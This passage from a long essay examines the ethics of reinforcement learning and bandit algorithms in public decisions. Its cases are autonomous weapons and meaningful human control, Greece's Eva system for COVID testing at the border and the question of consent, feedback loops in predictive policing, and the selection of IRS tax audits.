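A trained policy responds to whatever affected its reward in training, so whether it meets the tracking condition depends on how well the reward captured people's reasons. If surrender never changed the reward, nothing in training would have taught the policy to respond to it. Engineers can partly check this by running the policy in pairs of simulated scenes that differ only in whether the soldiers have their hands up. A policy that attacks equally often in both fails the condition. One that holds fire whenever it detects raised hands does better,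 but it may have learned to respond to raised hands rather than to surrender, and may still attack a wounded soldier who can't lift an arm.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who understands both what the policy can do and what it is likely to do in a particular place. This is difficult because the engineers know the reward function and the test results, while the commander knows the city and the enemy. Freezing the policy makes the condition feasible to meet, because a commander can study its failures before a mission. If the policy keeps learning, that knowledge goes out of date.

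### Can people control what they can't predict?

The philosopher Seumas Miller, whose *Shooting to Kill* (2016) examines when police and soldiers may use lethal force, argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon even if its behavior is unpredictable. Miller holds the people who design, deploy and supervise a weapon jointly responsible for what it does. In his view, none of them has to foresee every action if together they decide what the weapon is for and where it operates, and can stop it.

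Ordinary military practice supports this view. An artillery officer can't predict where each shell will land, and a captain can't predict exactly what a platoon will do in a firefight, but nobody concludes that they have lost control. If control required predicting every detail, people would not control most of what armies already do.

A learned policy can be unpredictable in a different way from artillery. Shells scatter in a known pattern. If nearly all of them land within 100 meters of the aiming point, an officer can protect a hospital by aiming at least 300 meters away. A learned system's mistakes may follow no known pattern. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of an AI that was trained to recognize soldiers with rifles but learned to look for people holding long, thin objects. It might attack a civilian with an umbrella or a crutch, however far that person is from the aiming point.

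The comparison with soldiers has a similar weakness. A captain can't predict a platoon's movements but can count on its members to know what a white flag means. It is uncertain whether a learned policy has that understanding, and a stop button doesn't solve the problem if the operator can't see what the weapon's sensors are detecting.

Miller's argument therefore works for limits that hold whatever the policy does. A commander who confines a weapon with a single missile to an empty stretch of sea for an hour has real control over it, even if the commander cannot predict its maneuvers. The argument fails where the commander relies on the policy to identify whom to spare, as is usually the case among civilians. The limits on area, time and number of attacks do not depend on understanding the policy, which is a good reason to restore them in any future treaty.

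### Dignity and accuracy

Better engineering might eventually answer many of these objections, but some people think a machine should not decide a person's death, however accurate it is. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, made this argument in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that a machine has no morality and cannot die, so it cannot understand what it is taking from someone, and that letting it decide treats the victim as an object to be processed.

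In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that future robots might obey the laws of war better than people do. He reasoned that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, and often because they have to shoot first to survive. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing. Arkin did not claim that existing machines were good enough to do this.

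If an autonomous weapon killed four civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, the case for it would be strong. Six more people would survive, and they and their families probably would not prefer that a human had made the decision. Defenders of the dignity argument have to explain why their principle matters more than those six lives.

Dieter Birnbacher also argues in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016) that much of conventional warfare shows victims no more respect than autonomous weapons do. A bomber's crew doesn't think about each person below, and it is hard to see why being killed by a bomb is more dignified than being killed by a robot. If autonomous weapons are wrong because they kill people without considering them as individuals, then most artillery is wrong for the same reason.

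The dignity argument is more persuasive when it concerns mercy. Soldiers have often chosen not to shoot an enemy even though the law allowed it. A weapon that selects people by their appearance removes that possibility from every attack it makes. Designers could program it to hold fire in some cases, but it would then be following a rule that somebody wrote months earlier without knowing whom it would spare. This argument is much stronger support for the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people than for a ban on all autonomous weapons, because some of those only shoot down missiles.

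The accuracy argument also tends to compare autonomous weapons only with unaided soldiers, which isn't enough to justify handing over the decision to attack. If software can recognize civilians better than soldiers can, an army could use it to block soldiers' shots instead of letting it choose targets. Suppose soldiers alone would kill ten civilians and an autonomous weapon alone would kill four. If the software recognized eight of the ten in time to stop the soldiers' attack, two would die. The real numbers could favor either arrangement, and soldiers would sometimes be slower with the software check.

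Greater accuracy per attack might not mean fewer deaths. An army that halves its error rate but makes five times as many attacks will kill more civilians than before. Nobody has published evidence that would settle how autonomous weapons compare with soldiers in real combat, and the governments that hold the relevant records mostly keep them secret.

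## Greece's border testing system and consent

In the summer of 2020, Greece used reinforcement learning to choose which arriving travelers to test for COVID-19. The system, named Eva, ran at all 40 entry points from August 6 until about the end of October, and its designers published their main results in Nature the next year. Greece had to choose because laboratories could not process enough tests for everyone and extra machines would have taken three to six months to arrive, according to Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*.

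Eva selected some travelers for testing partly to estimate how common the infection was among people like them. In reinforcement learning, this is called exploration, and these travelers had little chance to refuse it.

### From the form to the airport

Each household filled in an online form at least 24 hours before arriving, giving country and region of origin, age group, gender, point and date of entry, destination in Greece and contact details. Medical records and occupations would have helped predict infection, but the designers worked with lawyers, privacy scholars and epidemiologists to keep the questions to a minimum. Travelers could ask the authorities to delete their data. Removing names from the records was not enough to make people anonymous. If only one woman in her thirties arrived from the Maltese region of Gozo on a certain day, anyone with the passenger list could look up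 her result.

The answers on the form could have divided travelers into more than 500,000 groups. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how they reduced the number. Eva first grouped travelers by country, then split off a region, such as Madrid, if its results differed clearly from those of the rest of the country. It could also have split groups by age or gender, but did not that summer.

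Only about two in 1,000 travelers were infected, so the raw results for a small country meant very little. If Greece had tested 50 people from there, the share of positives would usually be zero, and a single positive would raise it to 2%. Eva therefore mixed each group's own results with the average across groups:

estimate = (S × average rate + n × group's own rate) / (S + n)

Here n is the number of people from the group who took a test in the past 14 days, and S is the weight of the average. The estimate for a group with thousands of tests depends almost entirely on its own results.

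Eva assigned each day's tests at midnight and had five minutes to send every traveler a QR code. At the airport, the code directed them to the testing area or to the exit, according to kythera.gr's *protocol for air arrivals*. Results took 24 to 48 hours.

The rules in the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Greece welcomes the world (Update, 15 June 2020)*, published about seven weeks before Eva started, let travelers continue to their destination after the test. Anyone who tested positive went into quarantine for 14 days at the state's expense. Greek Reporter described a stricter version, in which travelers had to isolate for 24 hours until the result came.

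### Testing people to learn about their group

Eva used a bandit algorithm, which treated each group of travelers as a slot machine and each infected traveler found as a win. Each group's index was its estimated infection rate plus the value of learning more about the group. The algorithm assigned tests one by one to the group with the highest index, as long as that group had untested travelers and the entry point had tests left.

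Suppose officials start with the same estimate of the positive rate for two groups, Beta(1, 49). This is a standard way to write a belief about a rate. It is equivalent to having already seen 1 positive and 49 negatives, so its average is 1/50, or 2%. That is ten times the typical rate in Greece, chosen to keep the numbers readable. The officials then test 400 people from the first group, and 8 are positive.

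| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Tests so far | 400 | 0 |
| Estimated infection rate | 9/450 = 2% | 1/50 = 2% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 4% | 0.6% | 14% |
| Estimate after one more positive | 2.2% | 3.9% |

Now suppose the officials have 100 tests today and 100 more once the results are back. Today's tests should find two infected people whichever group gets them. If the second group gets today's tests, officials can give the next 100 to whichever group then has the higher estimate, and those should find about 2.6 infected people. If the first group gets today's tests, the next 100 should find only about 2.1, because 100 more results hardly change an estimate already based on 400.

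The algorithm therefore favors the second group, although as far as anyone knows its members are no more likely to be infected. It tests them partly because officials know less about them. If Eva had tested only the groups that looked riskiest, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and would have missed a new outbreak among them. Some of the designers' collaborators at first thought tests done to gather information were wasteful.

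The delay in results made it easy to explore too much. If an algorithm updates its estimates only when results arrive, the second group's estimate stays just as uncertain after the algorithm assigns it 400 tests, and the algorithm keeps testing that group for up to two days. Eva instead recorded the expected result of each test as soon as it assigned one, which in the example is 0.02 of a positive and 0.98 of a negative. After 400 assigned tests, the second group's estimate becomes Beta(9, 441), the same as the first group's, before any results have come back.

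Bastani and colleagues checked how much this correction mattered for testing on September 1, 2020. Without it, Eva would have tested more than half of the travelers from a country with an estimated 0.54 infections per 1,000, and only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89 per 1,000. With it, Eva tested nearly everyone from the second country and very few from the first. Eva therefore found more cases and spared many people a test that would have given officials almost no information.

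### How much better than random?

Another method would have tested different people, so it is hard to know how many infected travelers it would have found. Bastani and colleagues estimated this by giving each positive result more weight the less likely Eva had been to test that traveler. If Eva tested 5% of a group and found one infected person, they would estimate about 20 infected people in the whole group. A method that tested 17% of the group at random would have found three or four of them.

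They compared Eva with four alternatives, each using the same number of tests at each entry point. One tested travelers at random, as Greece had originally planned. The others tested more people from countries with worse official figures. These are the results for the peak season, August and September:

| Alternative | Cases found, as a share of Eva's | Eva's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% | 1.85 times |
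| New cases per person | 69.0% | 1.45 times |
| Deaths per person | 72.7% | 1.37 times |
| Share of tests that were positive | 79.7% | 1.25 times |

The figure of 1.85 is correct, since 1 / 0.541 = 1.85, though the chapter prints the divisor as 0.547, apparently by mistake. The margin of error on the 54.1% is 8.7 percentage points, so the advantage over random testing could be from about 1.6 to 2.2. In October, when fewer tourists came and Greece could test a larger share of them, the advantage fell to 1.36.

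Random testing is a weak baseline, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. The last row of the table better measures what learning added, because a country without a bandit algorithm could have used the published figures. Eva probably did better than testing based on those figures because they describe a country's whole population, whereas people who flew to Greece for a holiday in 2020 were likely younger, richer and more willing to take risks.

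Eva's designers evaluated their own system and published only relative numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how many infected people it found. Their estimate also measures cases found at the border, not illness prevented in Greece. Eva tested about 17% of arriving households, and testing that share at random would find about 17% of infected arrivals. Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many, or roughly 31%, so about two-thirds of infected travelers still entered without a test.

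### Is this research on people?

Federal rules in the United States define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Since 2018, they have excluded disease surveillance ordered by a public health authority. These rules did not apply in Greece, but they show how regulators usually distinguish research from other work. By that standard, Eva's exploratory tests were not research. They were meant to guide the next few days of testing at Greek borders, and Eva discarded the results after two weeks.

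The designers published general findings in a leading scientific journal. They believed nobody had used a bandit algorithm on a national scale for a public decision with such high stakes. They ran a pilot first, but if the algorithm had performed worse than random testing, the people most at risk would have been hotel staff, waiters and their families, who never filled in a form.

Eva differed from the experiments that led to the Nuremberg Code because doctors already understood the procedure. Officials used the exploratory tests to learn how common the infection was in a group of travelers, and each test could also find an infected person. It therefore seems wrong to treat the tests as medical experiments that needed each traveler's agreement. But calling them surveillance does not justify them, because officials still imposed a burden on some people to learn something that would mostly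 benefit others. They owed the people they tested a justification.

### Why a traveler could not consent

The Belmont Report says that for consent to be informed, people must be told what will happen to them and why, understand it, and agree without coercion or undue influence. The Nuremberg Code also requires that they be free to leave the experiment.

Greece could have met the first two requirements more fully than it did. A notice could have explained that Eva selects some travelers because they are likely to be infected and others because officials know little about their group. The rules for 2021, when Greece used Eva again, were less clear than that. Greek City Times' *greece is open for tourists* (2021) called the screening "random" but also said a "targeted sampling system" selected the travelers.

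Under the 2021 rules, the screening was mandatory and the authorities could refuse entry to anyone who declined it, so better notices would not have made the test voluntary. A traveler who learns of the test on the day of the flight, after paying for a holiday, cannot freely refuse it. A similar problem arises in European data protection law, under which consent given to a public authority is often not considered free because the two sides are so unequal.

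Tourists who could as easily have gone to a beach at home partly consent to testing by choosing to travel to a country that tests visitors. This is much less true of a truck driver, or of a Greek citizen returning to see a sick parent. Accepting testing as a condition of entry is also different from agreeing to its purpose.

Greece could not simply have made the test optional, because people who suspect they are infected have the most reason to refuse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 travelers are infected, and half of the infected and a tenth of the rest refuse the test. Officials would then find 10 positives in 892 tests and estimate an infection rate of 1.1% instead of 2%, and the 10 infected travelers who refused would enter the country undetected.

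### What can stand in for consent

States impose many burdens without asking each person, and law is the most obvious of several things that can make this legitimate. A legislature can authorize border screening, and courts can stop officials who go beyond it. This safeguard was weaker for Eva than it is for a tax audit, because most of the travelers were foreigners who could not vote in Greek elections. A general power to test arrivals probably covers exploratory tests, since health authorities have long sampled people to track a disease. It would still be better for the law to say so openly and limit the share of tests that officials may use for exploration.

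Officials should be able to justify their choices in public. Eva's designers rejected a more complicated statistical method partly for this reason. Adding one invented positive case from one country cut that method's estimate for a second country by 81% and raised its estimate for another by 504%. No official could have explained this to a traveler from either place. Eva's simpler estimates let epidemiologists see where each number came from. But the charts of these estimates went to policymakers, and even the published versions leave out the countries' names, so travelers could not check whether Greece had treated their group fairly.

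The 2016 international guidelines for health research from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences let an ethics committee waive consent if the study has important social value, would not be practicable without the waiver, and poses no more than minimal risk. A nasal swab and a day of waiting would probably count as minimal risk. Two weeks in a quarantine hotel is a much greater burden, but officials impose it because a person is infectious, and that reason is equally good no matter how they chose whom to test.

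Equal exposure is harder to achieve. Eva gave a few tests to every group but tested almost everyone in the groups with the highest estimated rates. People from countries that send few visitors probably also took more than their share of exploratory tests, because officials always know less about them. In the worked example, two people with the same estimated risk face very different chances of a test. Capping each group's exploratory tests would reduce this difference but would find somewhat fewer cases.

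Travelers need a way to challenge a positive result. An appeal against selection would be almost useless, because the swab takes less time than the appeal. If a test wrongly reports an infection in 1 of every 1,000 uninfected people, and 2 in 1,000 travelers are infected, about a third of the positives will be false. The laboratories may have caught some of these errors, since the designers had argued for testing samples in batches of five and retesting each person in a positive batch. It would still be reasonable to offer a quick second test to anyone facing 14 days in a hotel.

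### The defense from random testing

The best defense of Eva is that random testing also burdens travelers whom nobody has a particular reason to suspect of being infected, and it finds fewer infections per test. Eva used about 5,400 tests a day. Greece would have needed about 10,000 random tests a day to find as many cases. If a burden on travelers is justified at all, it seems better to impose it where it achieves more.

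This is a strong argument, because the burden is the same swab under either method. It doesn't entirely answer the complaint about fairness, though. Eva chose people by where they came from, and some travelers might accept a less efficient system of random testing in exchange for equal treatment. But most European countries were already sorting travelers by origin that summer, and people from red-list countries had to quarantine on arrival even if they were healthy. Compared with that, a few extra swabs for travelers from one region are a mild form of unequal treatment.

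### When the harm is greater

An army could defend trying out a new weapon in the same way. Suppose its current weapon kills 10 civilians in every 100 strikes on military targets, and a new one would kill either 2 or 18, with equal odds. The army expects 10 civilian deaths from the next 100 strikes with either weapon. But if it tries the new one and then keeps whichever is better, it expects 6 deaths in every 100 strikes after that. As with the two groups of travelers, trying the uncertain option is no worse on average at first and leads to better expected results later.

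If the numbers were right, refusing to let an army experiment with its strikes could lead to more deaths, so the fact that weapons are terrible is not enough to reject the argument. It fails mainly because an army has other ways to learn. Greece could find out how common the infection was among its visitors only by testing them. An army can fire at decoys on an empty range, fly in simulators and attack isolated military targets first. These methods leave some uncertainty about how a weapon behaves in a city, but they can reveal that a weapon would kill 18 civilians per 100 strikes before it has killed any.

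The laws of war also leave little room for exploration. When commanders judge proportionality under Additional Protocol I, they may count only a "concrete and direct" military advantage. The Red Cross commentary on the treaty says that the advantage should be substantial and relatively close, and that long-term advantages should not count. Knowledge that improves next month's attacks is a long-term advantage. Eva's index added the value of information to the value of finding an infected traveler, but a commander who weighs civilian deaths must leave the value of information out.

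The substitutes for consent weaken even when the potential harm is much smaller than a missile's. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No public evidence shows that Uber had trained the car's software by reinforcement learning. The state had authorized such tests, and safer cars would benefit all road users. But Herzberg's death was far more than a minimal burden, and no appeal could correct it. Legal permission and a good public purpose could justify such tests only if the company had first made a death like hers very unlikely.

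Since 1996, American regulators have let doctors test experimental treatments without consent on patients in life-threatening emergencies who cannot give it, for example because they are unconscious. The existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient must stand to benefit directly. Researchers must also consult the community where the study will take place and announce the study publicly. When the possible harm is death, a small burden and a fair lottery are not enough to justify research without consent, and the person at risk must have something to gain.

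Testing an unproven weapon on an enemy's city, as Russia reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia, meets none of these conditions. The residents cannot vote in the attacking country or appeal to it. They gain nothing from the trial, the people who ordered it do not share the risk equally, and the attacker is unlikely to consult them. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids scientific experiments on civilians in an enemy's hands, but that protection does not cover people in a city that the enemy is only bombing.

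The judgment could be different if missiles were hitting a city every night and its own government proposed an interceptor drone that had learned to steer by reinforcement learning but had never flown over houses. Falling debris might kill someone, but the residents would benefit from the drone, they could vote against the officials who approved it, and there might be no proven alternative. The government could reasonably go ahead without asking each resident, provided it told them the drone was unproven and grounded it if debris began to kill more people than the intercepted missiles would have.

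## Police patrols and tax audits

Greece tested some travelers from every group, so officials could notice if they were wrong about a country. Many enforcement agencies have no such check. A police department that sends patrols where it has recorded crime will record more crime there, and the new records will seem to justify the patrols. Researchers have worked out how strong this feedback can become in policing, though nobody is known to have trained the police software by reinforcement learning. Others have tested bandit algorithms as a way to avoid the same feedback in tax audits, but only on past returns.

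### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with one patrol and two districts. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in the first district and a black ball for each one in the second. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back and go to the matching district. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same color.

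Even if crime is equally common in both districts, the patrols don't settle at half and half, because the long-run split depends on the starting records and on luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, the first district ends up with between 29% and 71% of the patrols in 95% of cases.

Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 11% of the time in the first district and 10% of the time in the second. If each district gets 500 patrols, the police add about 55 records for the first and 50 for the second. The first then gets slightly more patrols, which add still more records. Ensign and colleagues prove that the first district's share of the patrols drifts toward 100%, although it has only 11/21, or 52%, of the crime.

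With rates this close, the drift is extremely slow. If each district starts with 100 records, the first gets about 56% of the patrols when the second has 1,000 records, and 61% when the second has 10,000. Reaching 90% would take about 3.5 trillion records in total. The drift is faster if the crime rates differ more, or if the police discard old records so that new ones count for more.

The drift happens because the police count records without dividing by the number of patrols. A bandit algorithm estimates the reward per patrol, so it would eventually estimate the rates correctly, at 11% and 10%. But if its reward is the number of crimes discovered, it would then send nearly every patrol to the first district, where the rate is higher, and the patrols would be just as lopsided.

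Ensign and colleagues call the outcome a failure because they assume a different goal, that a district with 52% of the crime should get 52% of the police. They defend this goal only in a footnote about a city with exactly enough officers to stop every crime. The goal is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### The Oakland simulation

The crime figures came from a 2016 study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug offenses in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey.

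| District | Incidents on record | Estimated drug-use incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most records | 609 | 3.69 |
| Second most | 379 | 2.82 |
| Chosen at random | 7 | 2.36 |

The district at the top had 87 times as many records as the one chosen at random, but its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high. The estimates are also imperfect, because they apply survey answers to a simulated population. They measure drug use, and the police may have better reason to pursue people selling drugs on a street corner than people taking them at home.

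Ensign and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 days of patrols, using only crimes that the patrols discovered. The top district's share of patrols approached 100% when it was paired with either of the other two districts. Patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have given it 57% when paired with the second district and 61% when paired with the randomly chosen one. Each crime record had a 1% chance of being deleted every day, to imitate software that trains on recent data. The results were reportedly similar without deletion, though by the arithmetic above the drift should then take much longer.

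They also ran PredPol, a commercial program that assumes each crime makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Over 300 simulated years, its patrol shares varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right figure.

Police also learn about crimes from residents who call them, and in the model these calls don't depend on where the patrols go. For the districts with rates of 11% and 10%, the formula in the paper gives these results:

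| Weight on residents' reports | First district's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Giving residents' reports even a modest weight removes most of the distortion when the true crime rates are close. The feedback loop is therefore much more dangerous for drug possession, which hardly anyone reports, than for burglary. But the model assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which is doubtful where people distrust the police.

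### Throwing records away

The proposed correction keeps each new record with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols. Suppose the first district gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. The police discover 99 crimes there and 10 in the second district, so 91% of the raw records come from the first. On average, they keep 10% of the 99, or 9.9, and 90% of the 10, or 9. The first district now has 52% of the new records. The ratio of kept records is 11 to 10 whatever the current split of patrols, so the first district's share of patrols settles near 52%.

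A department could filter its records this way without access to the software's code. When Ensign and colleagues did this with PredPol, its patrol shares still fluctuated, but around the right figure. A department could instead keep every record and give more weight to those from places where a patrol was less likely to be, as the evaluation of the Greek system did with positive tests.

The correction works only if patrols record crime equally well wherever they go. Suppose patrols come across an offense 10% of the time in both districts, but officers record every offense in the first district and only half in the second. The corrected system would still settle at 67% for the first district, because it adjusts only for where police are sent. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if recording is uneven.

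### What police use now

A two-district model can't show that any real city has such a loop. A field experiment gives some evidence against one. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler compared days when Los Angeles officers followed PredPol's forecasts with days when they followed human analysts' maps, and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found PredPol. The experiment covered burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, and couldn't show whether the analysts' maps were biased in the same way.

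Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. The Markup, a news outlet, had checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than one in 200 matched a reported crime. If predictions are that poor, patrols based on them waste officers' time even without a feedback loop.

Other systems remain in use. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from July 2026, calls predictive policing one of the "most frequently misunderstood" strategies. In September 2026, 404 Media reported, as quoted in Techdirt's *predictive policing* coverage, that US Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers "not suspected of any specific crime". It is not known whether these units use reinforcement learning, or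 whether the results of the stops are fed back into their analysis. If the results are fed back, the loop would be more harmful than the one in the urn model, because it would lead police to stop particular people, not just to drive through a district.

### Why the tax agency audits people at random

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already audits some tax returns at random, which would prevent the urn's problem. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study carried out with the agency, describes two kinds of audit. The IRS uses operational audits to collect money, and picks returns that look wrong. For research audits, it draws about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups defined by income and tax credits, and checks them almost line by line.

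The IRS uses only the research audits to train its main risk score and to estimate how much income individuals fail to report. This keeps its earlier suspicions from biasing the score, but it requires the IRS to audit many honest people.

The agency needs the estimate as well as the revenue. The total gap between tax owed and tax paid was about $441 billion a year at the time, and Congress needs to know roughly how large it is and where it comes from to make sensible decisions about enforcement budgets or new rules. Federal rules also require statistically valid estimates of some improper payments, such as tax credits paid to people who don't qualify.

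### One set of audits for both jobs

Henderson and colleagues asked whether a bandit algorithm could do both jobs with a single set of audits. The algorithm treats each return as a slot machine whose reward is the extra tax an audit finds. Because the agency may never see the same taxpayer twice, a statistical model predicts the reward from 500 entries on the return. Each audit improves the predictions for similar returns.

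The Adaptive Bin Sampling method sorts tax returns into groups by predicted underpayment. It picks groups with high predictions more often, then draws a return at random within the chosen group. Because the agency knows each return's chance of an audit, it can correct for having picked some kinds of return more often than others.

Suppose 100 high-risk taxpayers owe an extra $10,000 each on average and 900 low-risk ones owe $500. The true average is $1,450. The agency audits 40 of the first group and 10 of the second, and finds $405,000, compared with about $72,500 from 50 audits at random. The average among the audited is $8,100, which is far too high. But each high-risk audit stands for 100/40 = 2.5 taxpayers and each low-risk audit for 900/10 = 90:

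(40 × 2.5 × $10,000 + 10 × 90 × $500) / 1,000 = $1,450

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in a particular year. If one of the ten low-risk taxpayers owes $20,000, that audit more than doubles the estimate because it stands for 90 people.

Henderson and colleagues tested several methods on research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and saw the results a year later. These are averages over 20 runs:

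| Method | Extra tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, most revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
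| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The differences in revenue among the last four rows are within the margin of error, so the algorithm gained nothing there from exploring. Taxpayers and returns vary so much from year to year that even the method without deliberate exploration kept meeting new cases. That method was much worse at estimating the gap, though. An error of 16.4% on $441 billion would be about $72 billion.

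Adaptive Bin Sampling removed nearly all of this systematic error, but given the spread, its estimate for a single year could easily be a quarter too high or too low. (The paper describes its variance as 1.7 times that of random audits, but 1.7 is the ratio of the standard deviations, 24.5 and 14.7. The ratio of the variances is about 2.8.) If the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of audits, as it usually does, 15,000 audits would reduce it from 24.5% to about 5%.

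The method also audited fewer honest people. Random selection led to about 319 audits a year that found less than $200, while the highest-revenue version led to about 226.

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating results from this research but would not use any model in the paper directly. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the IRS had begun using AI to choose its research audits and had not finished documenting the models. It is not publicly known whether those models include a bandit algorithm.

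### Race and the choice of target

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it doesn't ask taxpayers their race and its selection software doesn't use it. They estimated each person's likely race from names and addresses. Their data covered 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly from 2014 (Star Tribune, *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*). Audits were rare for everyone, and the gap was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points (Procedurally Taxing, *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*). Nothing indicates that the IRS selected these returns by reinforcement learning.

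Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Black taxpayers made 21% of those claims but received 43% of the audits of claimants, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. A Black claimant was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as a non-Black claimant, so auditing the poor more than the rich doesn't fully explain the disparity.

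Elzayn and colleagues trace most of the disparity among claimants to a policy decision. The IRS prioritized finding people who had overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to those who owe no tax. If it had audited the same number of claimants but looked for the largest total underpayment, fewer of those audited would have been Black. The agency would have examined business income more and children's eligibility less. Each audit would have cost more, but the audits would have found more unpaid tax.

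So more data would not have removed the disparity in this case, because the disparity came mostly from what the agency had set the software to look for.

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, acknowledged that the agency's own early findings supported the researchers' conclusion. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially cut mail audits of people claiming the credit, and the agency planned to change how it selected the rest. Cutting audits reduces the burden but not necessarily the ratio. If the IRS had halved its audits of claimants and chosen them as before, Black claimants would still have been 2.8 times as likely to face one. Werfel left in January 2025, and nobody seems to have published newer estimates of the disparity.

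### What the reward should be

Arrests are probably the worst reward to use in policing, although they are the easiest to count. Suppose a patrol in one district deters two burglaries and arrests nobody, while a patrol in another prevents nothing and makes one arrest for drug possession. An algorithm rewarded for arrests sends every patrol to the second district. An arrest is only a step toward safety, and rewarding it causes the same problem as badly designed reward shaping, where an algorithm can collect rewards for intermediate steps without reaching the goal.

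Revenue is a better reward for a tax agency, since collecting tax is its job, but the algorithm's choices depend on whether revenue is measured per audit or per hour of work. Suppose an audit by mail takes two hours and finds $1,500, and an audit of a business takes 30 hours and finds $15,000. An algorithm rewarded per audit chooses the business, while one rewarded per hour chooses the mail audit. This seemingly technical choice can move the burden from business owners to low-income parents. Henderson and colleagues also note that they left out deterrence, the possibility that an audit persuades other people to pay even if it finds nothing.

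In principle, a policing algorithm should be rewarded for the harm it prevents, but nobody can observe a burglary that didn't happen. Researchers can vary patrols at random and compare the crimes residents report to estimate how much harm the patrols prevent. Mohler and colleagues did this in Los Angeles and estimated in a 2015 study that patrols following PredPol's forecasts reduced crime by 7.4%. The reward also has to include a penalty for harm the police do, such as needless stops, because otherwise the algorithm would stop a thousand people to prevent one burglary.

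Equal treatment can't be the whole reward, because an agency that audits nobody treats everyone equally. Equal treatment can also mean several things. Suppose two groups have 1,000 taxpayers each, and 100 people underpay in the first group and 200 in the second. With 60 audits, the agency could audit 30 people in each group, or it could divide the audits in proportion to the number of underpayers, with 20 in the first group and 40 in the second. If it can't tell who is honest within a group, the second plan makes an honest member of the second group twice as likely to be audited as an honest member of the first.

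It therefore seems best to have the algorithm maximize the harm it prevents or the total unpaid tax it finds, within a fixed limit on how unequal the agency's treatment of different groups can be. If designers instead subtract points for unequal treatment, the algorithm can accept more inequality in exchange for more revenue, as the dogfighting agent could trade altitude for a good shot. Either way, the designers have to measure the differences in treatment, which is hard in a tax agency that doesn't record race.

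### Searching people nobody suspects

Exploration can correct some of these errors. In the tax experiment, adding some random audits reduced the estimate's systematic error from 16.4% to 6.1%. In Oakland, a few random patrols would have produced some evidence about the district with seven records.

The objection is that exploration involves investigating people nobody has reason to suspect. A random research audit can mean weeks of paperwork for a family, and more than half of the audits in the experiment found almost nothing. As at the Greek border, the people selected don't consent.

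How serious this is depends on what the agency does to people. Sending a patrol car down a different street burdens hardly anyone, so police can explore different places quite freely. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that police may not stop drivers at random just to check their papers. It later allowed checkpoints for drunk driving but rejected ones aimed mainly at finding drugs. Using a bandit algorithm to choose individual drivers to stop in order to gather information would therefore probably be illegal in the United States. The law is much more permissive toward tax audits. In 1964 the court held that the IRS doesn't need probable cause to demand a taxpayer's records.

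That difference seems right to me. A tax audit is unpleasant, but everyone who files a return knows one is possible, and audits rarely end in violence, whereas roadside stops sometimes do. The government could also compensate people for random audits, an idea the law professor Sarah Lawsky examined in 2008. Paying $1,000 for each of 15,000 research audits would cost $15 million a year, very little compared with the unpaid tax.

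Random selection can also be fairer than more complex forms of exploration. One method Henderson and colleagues tried gave a bonus to tax returns whose outcomes were hard to predict. It audited people with high incomes more often only because the model's errors were largest for them, and it didn't collect more money. In another country or another kind of enforcement, the people who are hard to predict could be immigrants with short records.

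Exploration also does not correct a bad goal. If the IRS had explored thoroughly while still looking for overclaimed credits, it would only have become better at finding them.

### What the law requires

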